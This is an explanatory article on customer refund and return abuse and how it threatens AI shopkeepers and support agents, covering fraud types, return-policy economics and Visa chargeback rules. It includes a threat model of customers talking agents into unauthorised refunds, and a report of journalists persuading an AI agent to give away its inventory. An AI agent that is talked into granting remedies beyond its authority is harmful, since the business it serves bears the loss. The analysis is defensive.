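# Customer policy abuse as a threat to AI shopkeepers and support agents

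## What policy abuse is, and what a retail AI agent can give away

Policy abuse means taking a benefit that a shop never intended its rules to give, by bending those rules or misstating facts. For example, a customer might wear a coat for a weekend and return it as new, or report a parcel missing after it has arrived. Zhang, Frei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding fraudulent returns and mitigation strategies in multichannel retailing* that scholars have written about dishonest returns since the 1970s. Most retailers regard them as regrettable but inevitable. Retailers have now begun to let AI agents answer customers like these and, in some cases, decide what they get. These agents may pay refunds, grant credit or cut prices without an employee watching. How they handle customers who already know how to exploit lenient rules depends on retail economics as well as software.

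### Where permitted use ends

A shopper who orders a shirt in three sizes, keeps the one that fits and returns the other two before the deadline has done nothing wrong. Retailers call this bracketing. It costs the shop money, but the return rule exists so that people can buy clothes they cannot try on first.

Return fraud is narrower than policy abuse. It means returning goods or claiming a refund while knowing that the rules do not allow it. The classic example is wardrobing, which means buying an item, using it and returning it as unused. Zhang and colleagues argue that wardrobing fits the United Kingdom's Fraud Act 2006, because the customer acts dishonestly, intends a gain and causes the retailer a loss. They add that many people who do it think they are only stretching the policy. Some policy abuse involves no return. A customer may collect a newcomers' discount twice, or exaggerate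 a grievance to get a goodwill payment, which is a refund, credit or discount that the shop chooses to give although its rules do not require it.

Card thieves use someone else's identity, but the customers described in O'Reilly's *First-Party Fraud (aka Friendly Fraud) and Refund Fraud* use their own names and cards. They receive the goods, then either deny receiving them or dispute the payment with their bank. If the bank reverses the payment, the reversal is called a chargeback. Software that checks whether the buyer is the real cardholder won't flag these purchases, because the buyer is the real cardholder.

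The industry uses its terms inconsistently. Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026) defines "refund/policy abuse" as using card-dispute protections to get an illegitimate refund, and "first-party misuse" as abusive behaviour after the customer receives a purchase. The two definitions look swapped. The kinds of refund and policy abuse that merchants report in the same survey are false claims of non-delivery, used or damaged returns and late returns, none of which needs a card dispute. *The evolution of first-party misuse*, from the Visa-owned company Verifi, reserves "first-party misuse" for customers who dispute a legitimate purchase.

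*The 2026 Total Retail Loss Benchmark Report* (2026) from Appriss Retail, which sells return-screening software, defines the terms differently again. It uses "abuse" for excessive but legitimate returns and "fraud" for malicious ones, and counts both bracketing and wardrobing as abuse. Its headline figures, 12% of returns abusive and 2% fraudulent, would change if it counted wardrobing as fraud.

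Some cases are hard to classify under any definition, such as a shopper who orders three sizes every week and sends most of it back. Optoro, a firm that sells returns services to retailers, considers this practice, known as bracketing, acceptable when occasional but abusive when constant, because the stock is off sale while the shop pays for transport and restocking. That seems too harsh, since the shopper has told no lie and has used the rule for its purpose, only often. The shop has an unprofitable customer, and it can warn that customer or change the rule. Calling the practice abuse would be fair if the shopper never meant to keep anything.

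Zhang and colleagues give a harder case. They consider it fine to try on a dress at home and return it, but not legitimate to try it on, take pictures for social media and then return it. By the definitions above, returning the photographed dress is policy abuse because the customer has had the use of it, and it becomes return fraud if the customer knew the shop would refuse. The dress comes back in the same condition in each case, so the shop can't tell them apart by inspecting it.

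Some customers dispute a payment because they have forgotten the order and don't recognize the name on their card statement. Verifi counts this as first-party misuse, along with deliberate disputes. The shop loses the same money either way, but an honest mistake isn't abuse. All these distinctions depend largely on the customer's intent, which the shop seldom knows.

### Why shops keep lenient rules

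A shop could end much of this abuse by making returns difficult, but it could also lose sales because customers look at the rules before they buy. In an Appriss Retail survey of 1,020 American shoppers who had returned something in the past year, 47% said they had at some point held back from a purchase over return-policy concerns.

*The Effect of Return Policy Leniency on Consumer Purchase and Return Decisions* (Janakiraman, Syrdal and Freling, 2016) is the best summary of the older research. This meta-analysis statistically pooled results from 21 papers and found that leniency increases purchases more than it increases returns. It also split leniency into five kinds, which do not all affect purchases and returns in the same way. *Study examines return policy effect on consumer behavior* (Magelssen, 2016) explains the five kinds in plain terms.

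| Kind of leniency | What the lenient version looks like | Effect found |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Full refund instead of a partial one | Raises purchases |
| Effort | No demand for receipt, tags or packaging | Raises purchases |
| Scope | Sale items and other exclusions can go back too | Raises returns |
| Time | A longer deadline | Lowers returns |
| Exchange | Cash instead of store credit or a swap | Lowers returns |

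Freling suggests that the odd result for time may be due to the endowment effect, in which people become more attached to a thing the longer they own it. In an example from *Don't cut the tags off yet* (2016), a shop that refunds the full price within 30 days is more likely to influence purchases, while one that refunds 80% within 60 days is more likely to influence returns. The resulting advice is to mix the dimensions and vary them by type of goods. For example, a shop might offer generous refunds but restrict which sale items can be returned.

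The meta-analysis measures purchases and returns, but not how many of the extra returns were dishonest. Freling also listed online selling, where AI support agents mostly work, as a topic for future research.

Studies of individual retailers reach similar conclusions. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can Product Returns Make You Money* describes a field experiment at a catalogue retailer in which a lenient policy produced more purchases, profit and referrals than a strict one. Montaguti, Neslin and Valentini (2025), in *Free-Riding Product Returns to Drive Profits*, followed about 1,500 customers of an online fashion retailer over five years. Returns were associated with more purchases and more returns later on, and the researchers advise against strict policies that aim to eliminate returns. Their evidence is weaker than the field experiment's because, as they acknowledge, the findings are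 correlational. The sample also includes only people who bought at least once a year, so it omits anyone who left for good after a bad experience.

Retailers risk a backlash when they tighten a rule that customers are used to. In the research behind Inside Retail's *Retailers tough return policies spark customer backlash*, people read about a fictional retailer that made its policy harsher, and even those who said they usually return nothing often reacted badly. The reaction was milder when the retailer gave a reason, such as a rise in abuse. Many shops now offer a refund without return, where the customer gets the money back and keeps the goods. According to the University of Notre Dame's *‘Returnless returns’ boost brands among consumers*, this can increase support for the brand as well as cut costs.

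A lenient return rule can be profitable despite some abuse, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a jacket sells for $100 and costs the shop $50. Appriss puts the average cost of processing a return at 30% of the item's value, so each return costs $30. Assume that the shop resells honest returns at full price and throws abused jackets away, so it loses $80 on each abusive order. Apart from the Appriss estimate, the figures are invented.

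| | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Honest orders | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Honest returns | 100 | 180 |
| Margin on jackets kept | $45,000 | $51,000 |
| Cost of honest returns | $3,000 | $5,400 |
| Abusive orders | 0 | 30 |
| Loss from abuse | $0 | $2,400 |
| Profit | $42,000 | $43,200 |

The lenient shop earns $1,200 more despite 30 cheats. At 45 abusive orders, fewer than 4% of the total, the advantage disappears, and each additional one costs the shop another $80. Leniency is therefore profitable only while abuse stays rare. It usually does, partly because cheating takes some effort and some nerve in front of a shop assistant. Anything that makes abuse easier to attempt or more likely to succeed can make the same rule unprofitable.

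### Two kinds of agent

These AI agents run on a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to reply to the text it receives. The business instructs the model through a system prompt, text placed before every conversation, which in a shop may include the return policy and limits on what the agent can offer. The agent acts through tool calls, which are instructions to other programs, for example to issue a refund.

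An AI shopkeeper runs a whole shop, including stock, prices and dealings with customers. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, opened a shop run by an AI agent, Andon Market, in April 2026. *World's first AI store manager* (2026) reports that the agent, Luna, received $100,000 and used it to sign a lease, bargain with suppliers and hire staff. The company also gave another agent a lease, a budget and full operational authority at a café in Stockholm, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the San Francisco store beyond marketing for Andon Labs.

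An agent with this much freedom can quote any price, invent a discount, hand out credit or give the goods away. It often writes the shop's rules as well, but it may lose track of them. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, an AI store manager, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but had lost track of the policy it had written. An agent could lose track of a refund rule just as easily. Customers can also persuade an agent to give things away. *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that *Wall Street Journal* journalists persuaded one AI agent to give away its entire inventory.

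An AI support agent has a smaller job. It answers customers of an existing business and can act on their orders. Depending on its tools, it may look up a purchase, cancel it, send a replacement, issue a discount code, add store credit or refund a card payment. An agent without a refund tool cannot issue a refund, although it can still promise one.

Within that limit, the agent has to interpret rules written for people. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on unclear passages in Amazon's return policy, such as the requirement that items be in "unused condition". A simulated customer asks to return something, and the conversation can end in a full refund, a partial refund, a gift card, a replacement, a refusal, a transfer to a human or the customer giving up. The researchers used a language model to generate 500 cases, then narrowed them to 40 that they verified by hand,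 each with more than one defensible answer. They tested four models, of which the newest from OpenAI was GPT-5, released in August 2025. The models disagreed with each other on identical cases, though each was more consistent with itself.

Human annotators disagreed too, so the problem is mostly unclear rules rather than a flaw in the models. Shops and other organisations have spent decades building escalation procedures, audits and precedent around their front-line staff, but Borkakoty and colleagues warn that an AI agent may work without any of these. A customer who is refused under one reading of "unused" has good reason to try again for a different reading.

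### Who the adversary is

Security engineers begin with a threat model, which describes who a system must withstand, what that adversary wants, what they know and what they can access.

A retail agent's adversary is usually a real customer with a real order. Most computer security relies heavily on keeping intruders out, but this person has a genuine account, is allowed to talk to the agent, and may well have had a genuine complaint in the past. They want money or goods, most often a modest amount, and have little interest in the shop's data or in breaking its systems.

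Policy abusers know the published policy, sometimes better than the staff do. Stripe's *Refund abuse* lists people who read a policy carefully for its edge cases as a separate category of abuser. Abusers also know facts that the shop does not, such as whether a parcel arrived or whether anyone wore a returned coat, and they learn from each reply they get.

Customers who abuse policies act mainly through the conversation. They can make claims, supply photographs, argue, plead, and come back later to try again. They normally cannot edit the order database or read the system prompt, so to get a refund that the rules forbid, they need the agent to make the tool call.

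### The five steps of a remedy decision

A remedy is whatever the shop grants in answer to a request, such as a refund, credit, discount or replacement. Whether a clerk or a program decides, the decision has five steps:

1. **The request.** The customer asks for something, say the price of a mug.
2. **The facts claimed.** The customer says what would justify it: the mug arrived broken.
3. **The check.** The shop compares the claim with a photograph, a carrier's record, the order history or the returned item.
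4. **The authority to grant.** The shop's rules say whether this clerk or agent may give this remedy, at this value, without asking anyone.
5. **The remedy.** Money, credit or goods change hands.

Shops deliberately skip steps, especially the check, because checking is slow and honest customers resent it. *A Game Theoretic Algorithm for Elite Customer Identification in Online Fashion E-Commerce* (2021) describes this choice at Myntra, an Indian fashion retailer. After a customer requests a return, a pickup agent collects the item from their door, and the company inspects it elsewhere before issuing the refund. Myntra wanted to drop the inspection for customers it could trust.

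The paper models this as a game that scores each side's satisfaction. If the shop refunds at once, both sides score 1 when the customer has kept to the rules, but a cheating customer scores 2 and the shop loses 1. If the shop waits for the inspection, an honest customer loses 1 and the shop scores 2, while both score 0 if the customer has cheated. The shop therefore scores higher by waiting whatever the customer does, and the customer scores higher by cheating whatever the shop does. As a result, both end up with 0, although each would have scored 1 if the customer had been honest and the shop had refunded at once.

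Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The usual way out is repeated dealings, because a customer who has bought from a shop for years and expects to keep buying there has something to lose by cheating once. The shop can refund that customer on the spot because it remembers them. An AI agent that sees only the current conversation has no such memory, so if it skips the check, it does so for strangers and regulars alike.

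Different abuses exploit weaknesses at different steps. In wardrobing, the customer falsely claims that a garment is unworn, and the check has to catch this by finding wear. When a customer says that a parcel never came, there is no garment to inspect, so the check can only compare the carrier's record with the customer's word. A goodwill payment may not require any particular fact, so the decision depends almost entirely on the authority to grant it. An AI support agent can confirm a purchase date or a deadline with a tool call, but it cannot physically inspect a coat for wear. If the limit on its authority exists only in the system prompt, the model has to apply that limit while the customer tries to persuade it to make an exception.

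## Returning goods against the rules

In much return fraud, the customer sends something back, such as a worn dress, a cheaper camera in the original packaging or an empty box, and asks for an ordinary refund. If the customer's account were true, the rules would allow the refund, and the clerk or AI support agent would have the authority to pay it. The shop therefore has to stop the abuse mainly by checking the customer's account and finding what is false.

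| Abuse | The false claim | Who can find out | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wardrobing | Nobody has used the item | Whoever inspects it, if use left marks | On arrival |
| Switched or stripped item | This is the complete item that the shop sold | Someone who opens the box and has the record of the sale | On opening |
| Empty or partly filled box | The goods are inside | The carrier by weighing it, or the warehouse by opening it | At drop-off or on opening |
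| Stolen goods | The customer bought the item | The shop, from its sales records | At the returns desk |
| False or borrowed receipt | The receipt belongs to this item | The shop, if it recorded the item's own number at the sale | At the returns desk |

Who bears the loss depends largely on when the shop pays the refund. A shop that inspects the goods first can refuse, leaving the customer to argue for the money. If the shop instead pays as soon as the carrier scans the parcel, it has paid before an employee opens the box and must recover the money from someone who may deny everything.

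Few shops pursue customers they suspect of abusing returns. Zhang and colleagues interviewed 18 retail managers and outside experts and found that some retailers have investigation teams that phone the customer. A manager at an electronics retailer said that people sometimes change their minds when called. But a dishonest customer can call the shop's bluff, prosecution takes lawyers and police time, and even camera footage from the packing warehouse often can't prove what was in a parcel.

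### Wardrobing

A customer buys a dress, wears it to a wedding on Saturday and sends it back on Monday for a refund. They say, or let the shop assume, that nobody has worn it. An employee checks for stains, wear and missing tags. If the dress looks new, the shop gives a full refund, as its rules allow.

Inspecting a garment before refunding it helps only if the garment shows signs of wear. If the shop refunds a worn garment before inspecting it, it loses the chance to refuse the return and often cannot resell the garment at full price. All 18 people whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed reported wardrobing, in which customers wear clothes and then return them, but the retailers could not put a figure on their losses. They recognise it only when an item shows wear, or when staff happen to see a frequent returner wearing it on social media. Influencers who buy clothes for photographs tend to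 be careful with them. One fashion retailer hesitated to ban a customer who had bought £15,000 of goods and returned £14,900 of them.

A shop can attach a conspicuous tag where the wearer could not hide it, and tell customers at the till that an item without its tag cannot be returned. Staff then only need to check that the tag is still on, instead of working out whether anyone wore the item. *Consumer Perspectives on Interventions to Combat Fraudulent Product Returns* reports a survey in which 485 people in the United Kingdom scored such measures from 0 to 100. They rated attached tags the most effective measure against every abuse in the survey except returning stolen goods. The scores are opinions about what would deter people, and the researchers did not observe any returns.

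It is less clear that shorter deadlines help. Zhang and colleagues recommend them, partly because retailers saw more wardrobing when they extended deadlines during the pandemic. They add that 442 of 497 shoppers in their own survey usually return fashion items within 14 days, so a long deadline helps few honest customers. But the 485 respondents in the other survey scored shorter deadlines below 50 on average. Those respondents are probably right about dresses, because a customer can wear one to a weekend wedding and return it before even a short deadline. A deadline should matter more for air conditioners, patio furniture and snow blowers, which some people buy for a season and then return. The shop also has to consider that Janakiraman, Syrdal and Freling found that longer deadlines lower returns overall.

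### Charging for the use

A shop that cannot tell which customers wore a dress before returning it can charge everyone who returns one. Hess, Chu and Gerstner argued for this in a 1996 paper on catalogue shopping, proposing a non-refundable charge that rises with the value of the order. UC Davis' *Controlling Mail Order Returns* quotes Gerstner describing the charge as "a tax or rental fee for the right to examine products". A customer who returns the goods gets back the list price but not the charge. The charge rises with value because an expensive item is generally worth more to someone who plans to use it and return it.

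Two years later, the same three economists worked the idea out in full in *Partial Refunds or Money-Back Guarantees?* (Chu, Gerstner and Hess, 1998). They start with a product that suits a given customer with probability *m*. It is worth *v* to the customer if it suits them and nothing if it doesn't. Values of *v* are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, *V*. Trying the product at home yields a share *t* of its value, which is small for a film that the viewer can sample for five minutes and large for a wedding gown. Returning the product costs the customer *R* in postage and effort, and the shop can resell it for *S*.

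Let *F* be the refund and *K* the part of the price that the shop keeps, so that the price is *F* + *K*. A customer whom the product suits will still return it if the refund, less the cost of returning, is at least as large as the value left in it:

*F* − *R* ≥ (1 − *t*)*v*

Someone who plans to return it whatever happens will order only if the expected use is worth the charge and the trouble:

*mtv* ≥ *K* + *R*

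The shop chooses both amounts to earn as much as possible, and the solution is:

*K* = (*mtV* − *R* − *S*) / 2

*F* = ((1 − *t*)*V* + *R* + *S*) / 2

This value of *F* is also the price that the shop would charge if it gave full refunds. So in the model, the shop does best to keep the refund at the same dollar amount and add a charge on top. To use invented figures, suppose that 1,000 people consider buying a dress worth up to $200 to them, that it suits 80% of them, and that wearing it for one occasion uses up half its value. A return costs the customer $10, and the shop resells returned dresses for $30.

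| | Full refund | Partial refund |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $70 | $90 |
| Refund | $70 | $70 |
| Orders | 875 | 625 |
| Dresses kept | 320 | 320 |
| Returned because they did not suit | 175 | 125 |
| Used and returned although they suited | 380 | 180 |
| Shop's takings, including resale | $39,050 | $44,050 |

The $20 charge removes more than half of the borrowing without losing any completed sales. However, 80 of the 125 people whose dress did not suit them had meant to keep it, and these honest customers each lose the $20 as well as the cost of sending the dress back. The charge is worthwhile only if *mtV* is greater than *R* + *S*. A shop has less reason to charge if customers get little from a trial or if it can resell returns at a good price.

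Many sellers in the 1990s already made customers bear part of the cost of a return. Chu and colleagues found that 12 of 20 mail-order computer dealers charged a restocking fee of 10% to 20%. Of 27 clothing catalogues, 18 refunded neither the original delivery charge nor the return postage, and only two refunded both.

The model assumes that all customers borrow items whenever they would benefit, so its example has an unrealistic amount of wardrobing. *Optimal Retail Return Policies with Wardrobing* (Shang, Ghosh and Galbreth, 2017) separates the number of customers who would consider wardrobing from the value they could get out of the item. In this model, partial refunds still deter wardrobing but also annoy customers whose purchase did not fit, so the best refund depends on both the number of potential wardrobers and the value they could get.

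An increase in wardrobing does the most damage when wardrobing is still rare. If it is already very common and customers benefit a lot from it, the shop can set its price and refund so that more wardrobing raises its profit, because it is in effect renting out clothes.

Shang and colleagues also let the shop offer a choice of terms, such as a low price with a small refund or a higher price with a large one. Someone who expects to keep a coat cares mainly about the price, while someone who plans to return it cares only about the gap between price and refund. Customers can therefore sort themselves by the terms they choose, and the shop doesn't have to accuse anyone. *Managing Opportunistic Consumer Returns in Retail Operations* (Altug, Aydinliyim and Jain, 2021) compares such a menu with refunds that the shop tailors after an analytics firm identifies the wardrobers. The menu was at least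 as profitable under some conditions. The researchers calculated all of these results and did not test the terms on real shoppers.

### Switched items and empty boxes

Charging for use does little to stop a customer who sends back the wrong thing. The customer claims to be returning the product the shop sold, but the box may hold an older, broken or counterfeit version, or the right product without its most valuable part. All 18 people Zhang and colleagues interviewed had seen such returns. Since the pandemic began, electronics retailers have often received machines with a component missing, such as the internal hard drive. The packaging is usually genuine, so an employee who checks only the outside will accept the return. If the shop has already issued a refund, it has lost the money and received something nearly worthless, while the customer still has the goods.

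The main check is serial-number matching. The shop records an item's serial number at the sale and must compare it with the number on the returned item before giving a refund. One retailer accepted a games console as faulty and refunded the customer without comparing the numbers. It found the mismatch only long afterwards, when the manufacturer refused to credit the console because that serial number had gone to a different shop.

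Serial numbers have other limits. Another retailer's numbers were so predictable that customers quoted the numbers of machines they had never bought. A matching number on the case does not show whether a part inside is missing, so someone still has to open or test the machine. Most ordinary goods have no individual number, only a product code that every copy shares.

Radio-frequency (RFID) tags, small chips that a scanner can read without opening the packaging, could identify each garment individually. A fashion retailer told Zhang and colleagues that it planned to move the chips from the swing tag to the care label so that it could tell whether it had sold an item, even if it came back faulty. Few retailers used RFID for returns at the time of the interviews. Their databases did not link tags to sales, and many had little control over the factories that would have to attach the tags.

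Some customers return an empty box and claim that the goods are inside. A carrier or drop-off point can catch this by weighing the parcel, one of the few checks possible before it reaches the warehouse. Weighing detects only the crudest attempts, since a customer can put something else in the box. Zhang and colleagues mention a 22-year-old whom police arrested over nearly $370,000 in Amazon refunds for packages that contained dirt. Weighing also works badly when only some of the goods are missing, since a pair of earrings hardly changes the weight of a parcel of shoes. If the shop refunds the customer when the carrier scans the parcel, it learns what is missing only after it has paid.

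### Stolen goods and borrowed receipts

Some people return stolen items for a refund by falsely claiming to have bought them. If the item came from the same shop, the shop pays for its own stock. Inspection doesn't help, because a stolen item can be genuine, complete and unused. The returns desk usually pays on the spot, and nothing about the item will look wrong later. Thirteen of the 18 interviewees reported this abuse, which happens mostly in stores.

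Searching the sales records for the transaction will expose an invented receipt. A borrowed receipt is harder to detect because it records a real sale of the same product. To tell the item sold from the item returned, the shop needs to put a unique number on each item and record it at the sale. It also needs to record which items come back. Zhang and colleagues found that when a shop logs only the amount refunded, customers can claim for the same purchase more than once. They also recommend refunding only to the original method of payment. This makes a stranger's card receipt much less useful, since the money goes to the stranger.

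Staff can commit the same fraud. One retailer discovered employees refunding themselves for goods that nobody had bought. It now requires a senior manager's signature on any refund above £9, which limits who can approve refunds rather than adding another check on the goods.

Akturk (2017), in *Essays on Consumer Returns and Retail Operations*, explains why refund terms affect wardrobers and thieves differently. A wardrober pays the price first, so any gap between price and refund costs them money. Someone who returns stolen goods has paid nothing and gains from any refund. Akturk modelled a shop facing both groups, using 2,187 combinations of invented values. Adjusting price and refund cut wardrobing and similar abuse by 99% on average, but cut fraud with stolen goods and receipts by only 51%.

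The contrast is more believable than the percentages, because Akturk measured the reductions against a shop that ignored abuse when it set its terms. In that shop, more than two-thirds of potential customers would have bought things only to return them. Still, the result supports item-level tracking, which catches a stolen item because the records contain no sale of it. Akturk lists Walmart and Target among the companies that use it.

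### Who does it and why

*Fraudulent Return Proclivity* (Harris, 2008) reports two studies of return fraud. The first looked for demographic traits linked to it, and the second tested psychological predictors while controlling for those traits. According to a summary by Zhang and colleagues, the most frequent offenders were young, less educated, thrill-seeking women.

Findings about women need careful interpretation, because some of the research surveyed only women and so cannot compare them with men. *Consumer Perspectives on Interventions to Combat Fraudulent Product Returns* describes an earlier survey of 535 women shoppers. Those who thought dishonest returns were easy or enjoyable were more likely to make them.

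Harris later studied how people get away with fraudulent returns, in research published in 2010. The study used 87 interviews with front-line staff and managers at 12 general retail outlets, and 96 with customers. Fraudulent returns were widespread among the people interviewed, and many had made them repeatedly. Because these people had agreed to talk about returning goods, their answers cannot show how common the practice is among shoppers in general.

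Zhang and colleagues list ten factors that helped fraudulent returns succeed. Four are knowledge of the policy, timing, the choice of product and past experience. The other six concern dealings with staff, and include the customer's manner, a lack of embarrassment and real or pretended personal connections. Much of the skill therefore lies in getting an employee to skip a check or ignore its result.

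Researchers often explain the motives with the fraud triangle, a theory from criminology that people commit fraud when they are under pressure, see an opportunity and can justify it to themselves. People easily justify fraud when the victim is a large shop. In the British survey, 43% of the 485 respondents knew someone who had made a fraudulent return.

A shop can do little about its customers' finances or consciences, so most of its measures reduce the opportunity to break the return rules. Shop assistants can also put people off by showing disapproval or anger, according to research that Zhang and colleagues cite. A customer who arranges the return through a web page or an AI support agent avoids that reaction.

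### Inspecting before paying

A shop that wants to inspect an item before refunding it needs to know which order the parcel belongs to. Some retailers in the interviews let customers post returns with any carrier, and struggled to trace them. Others had moved to a returns portal, where the customer enters the order number and a reason, and the shop issues a return label. Warehouse staff then know what each box should contain.

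Some shops use a return hub, where an outside company receives and checks goods for many retailers. One of these companies, Happy Returns, takes items at drop-off locations and sends them to warehouses. The consumer adviser Clark Howard visited one of these warehouses, in Valencia, California, for two television reports in November 2026. Happy Returns is especially concerned about "decoy returns", in which a customer buys one product and sends back a similar, cheaper one.

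According to WSB-TV's *Return fraud could be raising the prices you pay* (2026), Happy Returns catches most fraud at drop-off locations. Suspicious items that reach the warehouse go to a separate station, where workers photograph and scan them. An AI system looks for details the drop-off employee may have missed and can flag a possible mismatch. A worker then decides whether the return is fraudulent. In WSOC TV's *Warehouse uses AI to fight fraudulent returns* (2026), the company's senior product manager describes the worker's job as checking whether the AI is correct.

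Happy Returns told WSOC TV that fraud affects about 1 in 10 returns, but neither report includes a measure of the system's accuracy. To judge the system, a retailer would need to know what share of decoys it catches and how many honest returns it flags. The number of honest returns flagged matters a great deal if workers tend to agree with the system.

The clearer gain may be speed, as Happy Returns says that sorting which once took days now fits into an eight-hour workday. Faster sorting shortens the delay that inspection adds, so shops have less reason to refund early. Photographs should help most with switched items, where the software can compare the return with what the shop sold. They are unlikely to reveal that someone wore a dress carefully before returning it, and they cannot show whether a customer bought or stole a camera.

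## Refund claims where nothing comes back

A shop that requires a return can inspect the goods. It has much less evidence when a customer reports that a parcel never arrived, that items were missing or that the contents were broken on arrival. If the shop refunds such a claim without requiring a return, it relies on its own records and whatever the customer sends, which may be two sentences and a photograph.

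Honest customers make all of these complaints too. Couriers leave parcels at the wrong door, thieves take them from porches, warehouse staff forget items, and china breaks. A dishonest customer only has to claim that one of these ordinary problems happened.

If the carrier's tracking record ends at a depot, a customer who reports a missing parcel is probably right. The claim is harder to judge when the record shows delivery, because the customer may be lying, the courier may have been careless, or someone may have stolen the parcel.

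The tracking record doesn't help if the customer agrees that the box came but says an item was missing. The shop then needs to know what its packer put in the box.

A customer who reports damage admits to having the goods, so the shop could ask for them back, but often it asks for a photograph instead. Even an authentic photograph of a cracked plate doesn't show who cracked it or when, and no photograph can show that one side of a pair of headphones is silent.

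### When a return costs more than the item

Shops have good reason to pay small damage claims without a return, because handling the return can cost more than the item. Suppose that return postage costs $9 and inspection $5, and that 10 of every 100 customers who report damage are lying. If the shop demands the goods, the 10 liars give up, but the shop pays $14 for each of the 90 broken items the other customers send back, which nobody will buy. These figures are invented, and they make demanding returns look more effective than it would be, since in practice some liars would send something back.

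| Cost of 100 damage claims | $12 mug | $200 coat |
|---|---|---|
| Refund everyone without a return | $1,200 | $20,000 |
| Demand returns: refunds to 90 honest customers | $1,080 | $18,000 |
| Demand returns: postage and inspection | $1,260 | $1,260 |
| Demand returns: total | $2,340 | $19,260 |

By demanding the mugs back, the shop defeats every false claim and still loses an extra $1,140. With the coats it saves $740.

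More generally, let *P* be the price of the item, *h* the cost of handling a return and *q* the share of claims that are false. Refunding without a return costs *P* per claim, and demanding returns costs (1 − *q*)(*P* + *h*). Demanding returns is therefore cheaper only if:

*q* > *h* / (*P* + *h*)

For the mug, more than 54% of claims would have to be false. For the coat, 6.5% is enough.

This calculation assumes *q* is fixed, but more people may lie once they learn that a shop pays small claims on request. It also treats each claim separately. One person can make many claims that are each too small to check but add up to a large total, so a shop should count each customer's claims even when it investigates none of them.

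### From purchase to chargeback

If the shop refuses a refund, the customer can complain to the bank that issued the card. Some customers go to the bank first. Visa's guide for merchants describes how such a dispute proceeds:

1. **Purchase.** The customer pays by card, and the shop sends the goods.
2. **Dispute.** The customer tells the bank that someone else made the purchase, that the goods never came or that they arrived damaged.
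3. **Provisional decision.** The bank asks for details and decides whether the complaint qualifies as a dispute. If it does, the bank returns the transaction to the shop's card processor, which can take the money out of the shop's account.
4. **Evidence.** The shop accepts the loss or sends documents through its processor before a deadline.
5. **Outcome.** The bank accepts the shop's evidence or contests it. If neither side gives way, the case can go to arbitration.

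The third step depends on the type of complaint. According to SeamlessChex, a payments company, Visa automatically assigns liability when a bank files a fraud dispute, but not when the customer complains about delivery or quality.

In a false dispute, the customer has the goods and lies to the bank. A shop that loses the dispute is out the goods, the payment and the time its staff spent on the case. Visa advises shops to accept disputes they cannot rebut. A dispute over a $12 mug may not be worth contesting even if the shop would win.

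The evidence a shop needs depends on the customer's story:

| What the customer tells the bank | What the shop can send |
|---|---|
| Someone else made the purchase | Proof of delivery to the billing address that the bank confirmed, emails or photographs linking the customer to the goods, or matching details from earlier purchases |
| The goods never came | The carrier's confirmation of delivery to the correct address, or a signature |
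| The goods were damaged or not as described | The invoice and description, an answer to each complaint and sometimes a neutral expert's opinion |

Visa warns merchants that their return policy doesn't affect disputes about damaged goods, so a shop can't protect itself from these disputes by writing a stricter policy.

Honest mistakes are common too. RapidCents' *Visa Chargeback Reason Code 10.4* cites a Visa survey in which 35% of cardholders said they had mistaken a legitimate purchase for fraud. A clear shop name on the card statement might prevent some of these mistakes, but it won't stop someone who is lying.

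### Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0

Under Visa's ordinary rules, a bank can review a shop's evidence and still disagree with it. Visa's *Dispute Rule Updates* (2022) announced a stronger rule, Compelling Evidence 3.0, for disputes in which the customer denies making an online or other remote purchase. The rule took effect in April 2023 and prevents the bank from continuing the dispute if the shop's evidence passes a fixed test.

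The shop must show that it provided the goods. It must also find two earlier purchases on the same card, both made more than 120 days before the dispute, that the bank had not reported as fraud. Chargeflow's *Visa Compelling Evidence 3.0 Explained* (2022), a vendor's guide updated in November 2026, gives an upper limit of 365 days.

All three purchases must share at least two of four details: the customer's login, the delivery address, the device and the IP address, which identifies the customer's internet connection. At least one of the shared details must be the device or the IP address.

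The reasoning is that a thief with a stolen card number is unlikely to have used the owner's laptop four months earlier. The waiting period also helps because, according to RapidCents, a bank generally has 120 days to dispute a payment as fraud, so by then the customer has left both earlier purchases undisputed. But matching details don't prove who placed the order, since a teenager using a parent's laptop and account would leave the same ones.

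Das's *Compelling Evidence 3.0 (CE3.0) in the Pre-dispute and Pre-arbitration Environments* explains that shops can use the rule before or after a dispute begins. Before a dispute, Visa picks two to five earlier payments and the shop's system supplies the details. If the details match, Visa blocks the dispute. After one begins, the shop and its processor have to find two suitable payments themselves. Either way, if the evidence qualifies, the customer's bank bears the loss.

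Visa has since widened the rule. In October 2025, it began to qualify some American purchases automatically, using data from Visa Secure, its identity check for online payments. It planned to charge for successful qualifications from April 2026. The same month, according to the vendor Chargebacks911, shops gained the right to apply the test to fraud reports that had not led to a dispute. Visa can count these reports when it monitors a shop's fraud and dispute rate.

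A larger change on 24 October 2026 allowed purchases from other shops to count, so a customer's first order from a shop may now qualify. But once a dispute has begun, the shop's processor may submit only payments that it handled itself. Stripe requires all the earlier purchases to have been processed through Stripe. The new rules also stop shops from counting a device's ID and its "fingerprint", a profile of its software and hardware, as two matches. Chargeflow adds that a login can now belong to a service whose AI agent pays on the customer's behalf.

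None of this helps a shop when the customer admits making the purchase but says the goods never came or arrived broken. In those disputes, the shop still needs evidence about the parcel or its contents.

### Paid refund services

Some customers pay a refund service to get the shop to refund their order while they keep the goods. The service spares them the effort and nerve that cheating usually takes.

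Amazon sued one of these groups, REKK, in December 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that the suit also named nearly 30 people in six countries and that REKK advertised on Reddit and Discord. In its *Amended Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2024), Amazon accuses the group of stealing millions of dollars' worth of products.

REKK charged customers 30% to 35% of a product's cost to get them a refund while they kept the product, according to Courthouse News' *Judge orders Amazon fraud ringleader, ex-workers to pay $2.4M over fake refunds* (2025). Amazon alleged that the group manipulated customer service agents, phished employees, entered internal systems without permission and bribed staff who could grant refunds.

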